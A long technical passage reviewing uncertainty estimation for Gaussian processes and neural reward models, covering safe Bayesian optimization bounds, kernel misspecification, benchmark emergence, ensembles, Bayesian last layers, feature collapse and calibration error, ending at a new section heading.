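Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can work out an upper limit on the function's norm in practice. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but these need exact values of the function or give only lower limits, and none starts from the kind of information an engineer has. Choosing a huge limit to be safe can stop the search altogether, and it is unclear what would count as huge. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently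 ensure the safety of safe Bayesian optimization algorithms in practice while they rely on such an upper limit.

Their alternative uses a limit $L$ on the slope and a limit $E$ on the noise. If a trial gave a result of $y$, the true value at a setting a distance $d$ away is at least $y - E - Ld$. With a measured score of 1.5, a noise limit of 0.3, a slope limit of 0.5 and a safety threshold of 0, every setting within a distance of 2.4 is safe, whatever the kernel. The GP is used only to choose which of the safe settings to try, so a bad kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

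In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues reply that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as norms. They estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) did. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions consistent with the measurements and picks a value near the top of the range of those functions' norms. The estimate was too low in 2 of 200 tests, and the resulting search avoided unsafe trials in six simulated control tasks and on a real pendulum.

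The paper acknowledges that its method assumes the unknown function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which amounts to a prior. The control tasks are better evidence than the 200 test functions, which were also random sums of kernel bumps and so could hardly have exposed a bad prior.

Fiedler and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument because people can debate whether a slope limit is reasonable, not because slope limits are easier to measure. For example, they can check other benchmarks to see whether ten times more compute ever adds more than 2 to the log-odds, and an expert can explain why a new benchmark might differ. It is hard to imagine a similar discussion about whether a norm is 2 or 3.5.

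### Tighter bounds and a safety shield

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, obtain much narrower bounds by assuming that the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size. They bound the error by

$$\sqrt{v(x)}\,\sqrt{B^2 - c} \;+\; \text{a term for the noise}$$

where $c$ measures how much of the norm allowance the data have already used up. On a simple system with two inputs and noise of at most 0.1, their 95% bound averaged 0.50, while two older bounds averaged 5.7 and 7.5. The actual error averaged 0.07, so even the new bound was about seven times too wide.

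The improvement can make a guarantee worth having. For a simulated pendulum, the new bound certified, with 95% confidence, a 99.9% chance of staying in the safe region for one time step. An older bound, which holds with certainty, gave 49.9%.

Reed and colleagues still need $B$ and cite an existing technique for bounding it formally. This is hard to reconcile with Fiedler and colleagues' conclusion. Any such technique requires some knowledge of the function outside the data, because there may be distant bumps like the one at $x = 8$.

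*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process (GP) to supervise a system that learns by trial and error. Before each action, the GP predicts what would happen if the system took the action and then handed control to a trusted backup controller. The system takes the action only if the predicted states, including their error bars, stay within the safety limits and end in a region where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

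The guarantee assumes that the backup controller and its region are available from the start, that the system's dynamics have a limited slope, that the GP's error bars are calibrated, and that its predictions are close to Gaussian. In ten simulated tasks, the shielded system broke the safety limits early in training, before the GP was calibrated, but had a perfect safety record by the end. On the hardest task, a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it. The results support using a GP for short predictions when a fallback is available, which is much easier than forecasting three steps beyond the data without one.

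### What a wrong kernel does to coverage

Even with good constants, the kernel may be wrong. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, splits the true mean squared error into two parts. One is the error that the correct kernel would have made. The other is an excess from weighting the measurements wrongly:

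$$(\lambda_{\text{wrong}} - \lambda_{\text{right}})^\top\, \Sigma\, (\lambda_{\text{wrong}} - \lambda_{\text{right}})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the vector of weights and $\Sigma$ is the true covariance of the measurements. The excess can be tiny while the error bar is badly wrong. Suppose the function in the compute example comes from a Matérn-3/2 kernel, but we use the squared-exponential. At $x = 1.5$, the wrong weights add only 0.001 to the mean squared error. But the true mean squared error is 0.22, and the GP's estimate of it is 0.09.

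The next table gives the true coverage of the squared-exponential GP's 95% intervals when the function is drawn from a GP with a different kernel. Every length scale is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, as before.

| Kernel that generated the function | x = 1.5 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| Linear | 98% | 56% | 30% |

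Assuming too much smoothness does the most harm between the measurements, where the GP's uncertainty is lowest, while ignoring a trend does the most harm far from them. The linear case should worry forecasters more, because coverage between the measurements is slightly too high, so checking it there would not reveal the failure at $x = 5$.

More data don't necessarily remove the effect of a wrong kernel. Rivera shows that its effect on the error tends to a positive constant when the wrong and right kernels differ enough for unlimited data to tell them apart. In simulations, Rivera's corrected error bar generally did better than four alternatives, but it could be too wide when the kernel was right. Hadji and Szábo found in simulations that the overconfidence they had proved for squared-exponential GPs appears in ordinary regression and classification with small samples.

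Within the range of the data, a simple test can reveal a bad kernel. In *Kernel Model Validation*, Graziani and Ngom (2025) fitted a squared-exponential GP to a rough Matérn-3/2 function and compared its predictions with 80 held-out points. They added up the squared errors, scaled by the GP's stated variances and covariances. A correct GP would give a total of about 80. The total was 129, and a correct GP would give one at least that high only about once in 2,300 tries. The predicted curve was adequate, so a check of average error could have missed the problem.

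A total near 80 is possible even when the errors are too large in some directions and too small in others. Graziani and Ngom therefore convert the errors into independent ones and check whether each follows a standard bell curve. They began this work because their algorithm for finding manufacturing settings kept searching around the solution and needed 136 rounds in one run. It needed 18 rounds when they let it add terms to its kernel after repeated test failures.

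### Benchmark scores that jump

Smooth kernels and slope limits both assume that nothing changes abruptly between the data and the forecast. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models scored close to chance on some tasks up to a certain scale and then improved sharply, and they called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric, and that finer metrics often showed steady progress.

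A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a system must get all of them right, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step. If errors are independent, the results are:

| Tenfold increases in compute | Steps correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% |

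On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the two smallest systems would probably solve none or one, and a GP fitted to those scores would provide no basis for predicting 60%. The per-step results show the steady halving from the start. Log-odds for the whole task would also rise smoothly, from −10.2 to 0.4, but the smallest system would succeed only about once in 27,000 attempts.

The reply has limits. Someone has to find the finer metric, preferably before the jump. Users usually care about the whole task, so for them the jump from 1% to 36% is real, even if it was predictable. The argument also doesn't show that every ability improves steadily beneath such jumps.

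In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random seeds. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned a skill and those that hadn't, and the chance of learning it changed gradually with scale. A researcher who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump in performance even though the underlying probabilities change smoothly. A calibrated forecast near such a threshold has two peaks, which a GP's single bell curve can't represent.

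A small gain in ability could also multiply a system's time horizon by up to 15, because Fithian's re-analysis found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard.

Forecasters have good reason to look for a finer metric before forecasting, but not to assume that jumps in performance are impossible. If we estimate from related benchmarks a 10% chance of an unexplained jump per tenfold increase in compute, the chance of at least one within three such increases is 27%. A 95% interval that ignores this is too narrow, even if its kernel fits the data well. Separately, several smooth growth curves can fit the same data and diverge later.

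### Rewards that are discontinuous by nature

Some quantities do change sharply when a setting changes slightly. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by $a$ at each step. If $a$ is 0.9999, an initial distance of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If $a$ is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A reward based on that distance would therefore change enormously when $a$ changes by only 0.0002.

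Mathematical proofs are a starker case than the two answers about a drug in pregnancy. A correct 40-step proof and a copy with one false step may also be almost identical but deserve opposite rewards. Suppose the two are 0.01 apart in a reward model's representation and have rewards of 1 and 0. Any valid slope limit must then be at least 100, so a label on one proof doesn't narrow the possible reward of another 0.01 away, because rewards only run from 0 to 1. If 30% of small edits break a proof, a distance-based model can do no better than give an unlabelled neighbour of a correct proof a 70% chance of being correct. Labelling more neighbours would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal which edits break the proof.

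Using a finer metric as a reward is risky here. The share of correct steps varies more smoothly than the all-or-nothing verdict, and it might help forecast when AI systems will be able to write such proofs. But as a reward, it would give the broken proof 0.975 out of 1, so training on it would give a system little incentive to fix the last step.

A better approach is to keep the all-or-nothing reward but predict whether each step is correct. Suppose a learned checker accepts 99% of correct steps and 5% of false ones, and its errors are independent. If a proof must pass at every step, the checker accepts a correct 40-step proof 67% of the time and one with a single false step 3% of the time. This removes the assumption that similar proofs deserve similar rewards, but the checker still has to work on kinds of steps absent from its training data. For proofs in a formal language, a program can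 verify every step exactly, so the reward needs no extrapolation.

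## Getting uncertainty from a neural network

Someone has to supply a GP's inputs, such as compute, the angle of a golf shot or an embedding that happens to reflect quality. Nearly all reward models for chatbots are neural networks because these learn their own features from raw text. A typical one is a modified language model that turns a prompt and a response into a list $z$ of a few thousand numbers, the features. A final layer, called the head, computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features, $r = \theta^\top z$. Training on annotators' choices sets the weights.

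Researchers have found several ways to add an error bar to this single number, but they don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty.

### Ensembles

The simplest way is to train $K$ reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random weights. Their average is the prediction and their standard deviation is the error bar:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

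The labels push the members of an ensemble to agree about responses like the labelled ones, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't include aleatoric uncertainty. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair and every member predicts that split, the members don't disagree. Their disagreement also misses any error they all share. If they have all learned that a confident tone earns a high reward, they will agree in giving a high reward to a false response that sounds confident.

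Training and running ten whole models takes ten times the computing resources of one. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for training by freezing the original weights and adding a product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, each ensemble member has 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 17 million. Scoring a response still takes a full pass through the network for every member. Running the language model once and training $K$ small heads on its features takes fewer resources. Heads trained on the same features can easily end up alike, so *RewardUQ* penalises each one for moving away from its own random starting weights.

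An ensemble with few members gives a noisy error bar. If the members' rewards follow a bell curve, the standard deviation from five members is typically off by about a third.

### Centring the rewards

Each member's rewards include an arbitrary constant, which cancels in comparisons but not in the formula for $u$. Suppose three members score responses A and B to the same prompt:

| Member | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference | Chance that A wins |
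|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 3 | −2.9 | −3.8 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | |

The members almost agree about the comparison, but the error bar on A's reward is ±5.0. *RewardUQ* calculates the highest plausible preference for A from the top of A's reward range and the bottom of B's, and the lowest from the bottom of A's and the top of B's. With reward ranges of one standard deviation on each side, the plausible preference for A would run from practically 0% to practically 100%.

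Centring removes the constants by subtracting each member's average reward for the two responses. This leaves A with rewards of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45 and an error bar of ±0.05. The training penalty in *RewardUQ* has a similar effect, because it adds the square of $r(A) + r(B)$ to the loss for every labelled pair.

A single constant per member may not be enough. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a member can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. The penalty controls those constants only for prompts in the training data. For a new prompt, subtracting each member's reward for a reference response to that prompt is safer, because the error bar then describes the difference in reward between the two responses.

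### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share $p$ of a layer's values to zero at each step and divides the rest by $1-p$. Monte Carlo dropout continues this at prediction time, scores the same response many times, and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the error bar. If we apply it to the features just before the head, we can calculate the variance exactly:

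$$\text{variance} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and the reward is 2.0. The error bar is ±0.07 if 100 features contribute 0.02 each, and ±0.67 if one feature contributes the whole 2.0. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so more data affects the error bar only by changing the weights and features. The variance measures how much the reward depends on a few features. This is at best loosely related to how much evidence supports the reward, although people usually treat the variance as epistemic.

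The dropout version in *RewardUQ* fine-tunes a language model on the preferences instead of adding a reward head. It derives a response's reward from how much more probable the response has become than under the original model. This leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. Dropout acts only before the final layer, so the earlier layers, which take most of the compute, run only once for all the dropout samples.

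### The Laplace approximation and the Bayesian last layer

An ensemble samples a few sets of weights that fit the labels. The Laplace approximation instead puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting set, as Chu and Ghahramani did for reward values. Its covariance is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the loss includes a term for the prior on the weights. This is impractical for a whole network, because $H$ would have a billion billion entries for a billion weights.

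A Bayesian last layer applies the approximation to the head alone. With 4,096 features, $H$ has 17 million entries and takes up about 134 megabytes. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, differentiating the Bradley–Terry loss twice gives

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w = p(1-p)$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses and $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice. A pair with even odds has a weight of 0.25, and a pair with 88% odds has 0.10, because the result of a comparison that is almost certain tells us little. The variance of a response's reward is then

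$$u^2 = z^\top H^{-1} z$$

Suppose a reward model has two features, the second of which responds only to Welsh. Annotators have labelled 100 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The fitted reward rises by 1 per unit of the first feature, so each pair has a weight of about 0.197. With $\lambda = 1$, $H$ is diagonal with entries 20.7 and 1. The error bar for a unit of the first feature is $\sqrt{1/20.7}$, or ±0.22, while for a unit of the second it is still the prior's ±1.00. These error bars measure epistemic uncertainty, and they correctly show what the labels don't cover, provided that the network has a feature for it.

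The constants can inflate the variance here too. Any feature that is the same for both responses in every pair, such as one that describes the prompt, contributes nothing to the sum in $H$, so its weight keeps its full prior variance. That variance is included in $z^\top H^{-1} z$ even though it can't affect any comparison. Using the variance of the difference between two rewards, $(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')$, removes it.

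*RewardUQ* leaves out the weights $w$ because they change whenever the head does, and recomputing $H$ after every new batch of labels would be slow. Without the weights, the 100 pairs in the two-feature example would count as 100 units of evidence instead of about 20, and the first error bar would shrink from 0.22 to 0.10. Multiplying all the error bars by a constant could correct the first one, but it would also widen the ±1.00 for Welsh, which was already right.

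### Networks that output their own spread

A network can also have a second output for the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, so that

$$p(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \Phi\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between annotators. Comparisons can't determine its scale, because rewards of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 imply the same 76% preference as rewards of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

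Fang and colleagues prove that two fixed thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of being rated above −1 and a 50% chance of being rated above 1. The first threshold is one standard deviation below the mean and the second is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues generated the threshold labels by scoring each response with another reward model or a language-model judge and cutting the scores at two points. Some of the fitted spread may therefore reflect how hard those scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

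In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a second output to express confidence in the preference probability. Their reward model reads example comparisons along with the prompt, then outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response. The utilities set the mean $\mu$ of a Beta distribution over the preference probability, and the confidence scores set its concentration $\tau$. The distribution's variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)$, which looks like epistemic uncertainty.

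However, one of their own theorems shows that if the network can fit each training pair freely, the best value of $\tau$ under a uniform prior is $2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty chosen by the developer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\tau$ is 12 for every pair with one example and 162 with 16 examples. The amount of confidence then depends only on $N$ and $\lambda$, whether or not the examples are relevant to the pair.

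If the labels are numerical ratings, a network can output quantiles instead. To train it to predict the 90th percentile, the loss weights each point of underprediction nine times as heavily as each point of overprediction. The total loss is lowest when 90% of the ratings fall below the prediction. Like a variance output, quantiles describe the spread of the labels. For an unfamiliar response, both are extrapolations, and the network doesn't estimate how wrong they might be.

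| Method | Kind of uncertainty | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of whole models | Epistemic, except for shared errors | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble of adapters | Epistemic, with more shared errors | $K$ full passes, but only one large model to store |
| Ensemble of heads | Epistemic, taking the features as given | One full pass and $K$ tiny ones |
| Dropout before the last layer | Loosely epistemic | One full pass and $K$ tiny ones |
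| Bayesian last layer | Epistemic, taking the features as given | One full pass and a matrix product |
| Variance or quantile output | Aleatoric | One full pass |

### Infinitely wide networks

A Bayesian last layer is the same as a GP with the linear kernel $z^\top z'/\lambda$ on the network's features. There is also a link that doesn't depend on trained features. Take a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units and random weights:

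$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x)$$

Before training, $f(x)$ is a sum of $M$ independent terms with the same distribution. As $M$ grows, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian, and makes the values at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so the network becomes a GP. Its architecture sets the kernel. The most common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the $w_j$ are standard Gaussian and the $v_j$ have variance 2, the kernel is

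$$k(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\alpha + (\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the inputs.

We can apply this kernel to the two benchmark scores from the compute example, adding a constant 1 to the input so that the network can learn an intercept. At $x = 5$, the prediction is 3.12 ± 1.33, close to the linear kernel's 3.07 ± 1.27 and far from the squared-exponential kernel's 0.01 ± 1.00. Choosing a wide ReLU network therefore amounts to assuming that the trend continues, even if nobody intended to assume that.

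For trained networks, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on a related result. Train a very wide network to convergence by gradient descent on squared error, and average its predictions over random starting weights. The average equals the posterior mean of a GP with the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

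which treats two inputs as similar if they respond similarly to small changes in the weights. The result concerns the mean. The spread of an ensemble of such networks generally differs from that GP's variance. The kernel also stays fixed during training in this limit, whereas real reward models gain much of their accuracy by changing their features.

### Far from the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. If we keep moving away from the origin in one direction, we eventually enter a region and never leave it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every such path, because the differences between its class scores keep growing. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't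 prevent this. In a ReLU reward model, the difference between two responses' rewards would keep growing, and the predicted preference would approach certainty.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Bayesian last layer limits this confidence in two-way classification, which is the form that a preference takes. If the reward difference has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predicted preference is approximately

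$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Far from the data, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow in proportion to distance, so the fraction levels off. The adjustment never changes which response the model prefers.

The theorem rules out complete certainty, but the limit can still be very high. Along the well-labelled feature in the two-feature example, the predicted preference is 73% for a difference of 1 and approaches 99.93% as the difference grows. That is much too confident if preferences level off beyond the labelled range. A larger prior variance lowers the confidence, but even an infinite variance only lowers the limit to 99.92% in this example, because the 100 labels have already determined the slope. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a guarantee similar to the theorem's without a distribution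 over weights, by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that simple ReLU networks become almost linear just outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to their predictions there had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks extrapolated linear functions correctly if the training data covered every direction, but they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

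In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead that networks' predictions moved towards a constant as they rotated images, added noise or switched from photographs to sketches. This constant was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features in the later layers, so the networks' built-in constants determined the output. The pattern held for several architectures and losses and for one text data set, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network.

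These findings are compatible because the two studies moved inputs away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made a few input numbers larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs with thousands of numbers. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that in very high dimensions, the neural tangent kernel of a wide ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, which would explain Kang and colleagues' result.

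Ziomek and colleagues also prove that architecture can prevent straight-line extrapolation. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, some training sets make a very wide ReLU network's average prediction grow without limit. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set. In one test, they trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. $R^2$ on the larger proteins was 0.50 with normalisation and 0.31 without, although the scores on the smaller proteins were almost equal. They acknowledge that bounded predictions aren't always better, because sometimes the trend continues beyond the training data.

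Language models normally contain many normalisation layers of this or a similar kind, and an unfamiliar text is a new combination of familiar words, not a familiar text multiplied by 1,000. Kang and colleagues' account is therefore probably the better guide to reward models. If every response gets the same reward, every predicted preference is 50%, which is suitably cautious. But a model that falls back to an average reward on unfamiliar text can also score gibberish above a familiar bad answer.

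A Bayesian last layer can also give an unfamiliar response a smaller error bar than a familiar one if the unfamiliar response has smaller features. In the two-feature example, shrinking a response's features from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0) reduces its error bar from 0.22 to 0.07. If the features also point partly in an unlabelled direction, as (0.3, 0.3) does, the error bar grows to 0.31. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs' features both shrank and moved outside the directions that the next layer mainly used, so the error bar could grow or shrink overall.

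More recent work treats extrapolation as a choice of assumptions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trained a network on $\sin(x)$ between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions levelled off and were badly wrong. When the same architecture received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, its relative error fell below 1%. This works only if someone already knows the function is periodic, just as a periodic kernel works only if it has the right period.

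### Feature collapse

Deep kernel learning accounts for distance from the data by applying a kernel, such as the squared-exponential, to a neural network's features $h(x)$. The covariance between two inputs is then $k(h(x), h(x'))$. Training adjusts the network and the kernel settings together, often by maximising the marginal likelihood. This could separate the two answers about a drug in pregnancy, because the network can learn to put "safe" and "unsafe" far apart.

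Training encourages the network to ignore anything that doesn't help predict the labels. If every labelled answer with citations cites real sources, training doesn't push the network to represent whether a source exists. An answer with invented citations can then get almost the same features as a good answer, and the GP will predict almost the same reward for it with low uncertainty. This problem, called feature collapse, also affects Bayesian last layers and ensembles of heads, because no calculation on the features can recover a difference they don't contain.

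*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which tries to make the features preserve distances between inputs. Many networks use residual layers, which add a learned change $g(x)$ to their input $x$. SNGP rescales the weights after every training step, a procedure called spectral normalisation, to limit how fast $g$ can vary. If two inputs' changes never differ by more than a fraction $c$ of the distance between the inputs, then

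$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

With $c = 0.1$ and ten layers, two inputs that start 1 apart end up between 0.35 and 2.6 apart, so they can't collapse together. With $c = 0.5$, they could end up as little as 0.001 apart. SNGP also replaces the head with an approximate GP. Scoring an input takes one forward pass and a small extra calculation for the epistemic variance.

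A follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), distinguishes between an input's distance to the training data and its distance to the decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided. A standard classifier's confidence reflects only distance to the boundary. A reward model's predicted preference has the same limitation, because it is close to 50% whenever two rewards are similar, no matter how many labels support them.

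Preserving distances between inputs helps only if those distances reflect differences relevant to the task. A safe and an unsafe answer that differ in one word start close together, and a small $c$ stops the network from moving them far apart. A large $c$ allows that separation but also allows the network to merge inputs that should stay apart.

### How uncertainty shrinks with data and model size

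In a Bayesian linear model with fixed features, epistemic variance is roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how epistemic uncertainty changes with $N$ in neural networks. They split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts as *RewardUQ* does, but used entropy, another measure of spread, instead of variance. If two ensemble members give a response a 10% and a 90% chance of winning, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

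With dropout, ensembles and other Bayesian methods, epistemic uncertainty mostly fell as a power law in the number of training examples $N$, as $N^\gamma$ with negative $\gamma$. The exponent varied with the architecture, the uncertainty method and the training procedure, and no theory predicts it. On a toy problem, the trend up to a few thousand examples accurately predicted the epistemic uncertainty at a million.

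Some results show how much measured uncertainty depends on the method. When the researchers combined dropout with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty often fell with more data, which real randomness in the labels wouldn't do. As image networks of one type grew, epistemic uncertainty rose under one Bayesian method and stayed about the same under dropout. In another type of network, it fell slowly with size.

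In the result closest to reward modelling, Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 on two text data sets, using a Laplace approximation for the adapters. The model's uncertainty stayed flat however much of the fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that pretraining on massive amounts of text had already removed most of the uncertainty the method could detect. But a language model doesn't learn from pretraining what a particular group of annotators prefers, so flat uncertainty is not evidence that more labels would be useless.

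Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that such studies measure only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, which they define as how much pooling the members' predictions reduces the average loss. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling, including every error the members share. In the publicly available language models they studied, making the models ten times larger reduced the visible part by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. Ensembles therefore reveal a larger share of epistemic uncertainty as models grow, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

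An ensemble gives its full benefit only if its members are trained separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that shared the first part of training and then continued on the same data in different orders. Sharing a fraction $q$ of the training removed about $0.857\,q^{0.445}$ of the disagreement, so models that separated halfway lost 63% of it. Pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed even less, only a half to a quarter as much as fully trained models that separated at the same point. Adding a penalty to force the members apart increased their disagreement, but mainly by making each one worse.

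Reward-model ensembles usually start from a single pretrained language model, so their members share nearly all their training. If rewards behave like the next-word predictions in this study, adapters that separate after five eighths of training have only about 8% to 15% of the variance of independent models, so their error bars are 28% to 39% as wide. Building each member on a separately pretrained language model would avoid this, but would require running $K$ different models. The members would still share the annotators' mistakes because they would learn from the same labels.

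## Checking calibration inside and outside the training range

The training loss doesn't show whether an ensemble's error bars are too narrow, even if they are only a third as wide as they should be. To check, we have to compare the ensemble's predictions with outcomes it didn't see in training, and the result depends heavily on which outcomes we hold back.

### Choosing the split

A random split assigns each labelled case to the training or test set by chance. Most test cases then closely resemble a training case, such as another pair of responses to the same prompt, so the split tests interpolation. To test extrapolation, we have to hold out whole groups of cases that differ from the training data in roughly the way future cases will.

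| Cases held out | For a reward model | For a capability model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pairs | Any scores |
| Latest | Pairs labelled after a cut-off date | Systems released after a cut-off date |
| One source | All pairs from one labelling project | All tasks from one benchmark |
| One model family | Responses written by one developer's models | Systems from one developer |
| Most distant | Responses least like the training responses | The systems with the most compute |

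A random split would not have revealed the earlier failure of a squared-exponential GP on a straight-line function, because the GP's intervals were wrong only outside the measured range.

A reward model can be given unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or both. New users mainly bring new prompts, while policy training mainly changes the responses. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses affect calibration differently, so it makes sense to hold out each separately.

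If we plan to adjust the model's calibration, we need a third set of cases for that, because the cases we use for the adjustment will make the model look better calibrated than it is.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). We sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average with what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average stated probability in } b - \text{observed frequency in } b\big|$$

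where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Suppose a reward model predicts 400 held-out comparisons, and we bin them by the probability it gives to its favourite.

| Bin | Comparisons | Average stated probability | Favourite won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 200 | 55% | 120 (60%) | 0.05 |
| 65–85% | 100 | 75% | 75 (75%) | 0 |
| 85–100% | 100 | 95% | 85 (85%) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.05.

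With one bin instead of three, the average stated probability would be 70%. The favourite won 280 of 400 comparisons, also 70%, so the ECE would be 0. The model is underconfident about close comparisons and overconfident about easy ones, and these errors cancel in a wide bin.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem of showing gaps that may be due to chance. If a bin contains ten comparisons and the favourite's true chance is 70% in each, even a perfect forecaster will show an average gap of 0.11. With 1,000 comparisons, the average gap falls to 0.012. In the table, the gap in the bottom bin is 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, but the gap in the top bin is 4.6 standard errors, so it probably isn't.

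*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on short texts from three simulated worlds, where the exact probability of every outcome could be calculated. In two of the worlds, a related measure of calibration error within groups of cases was above zero even for the true probabilities. Before drawing conclusions from an ECE, we should therefore simulate the ECE a perfect forecaster would get with the same bins and sample size.

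### Coverage, width and proper scores

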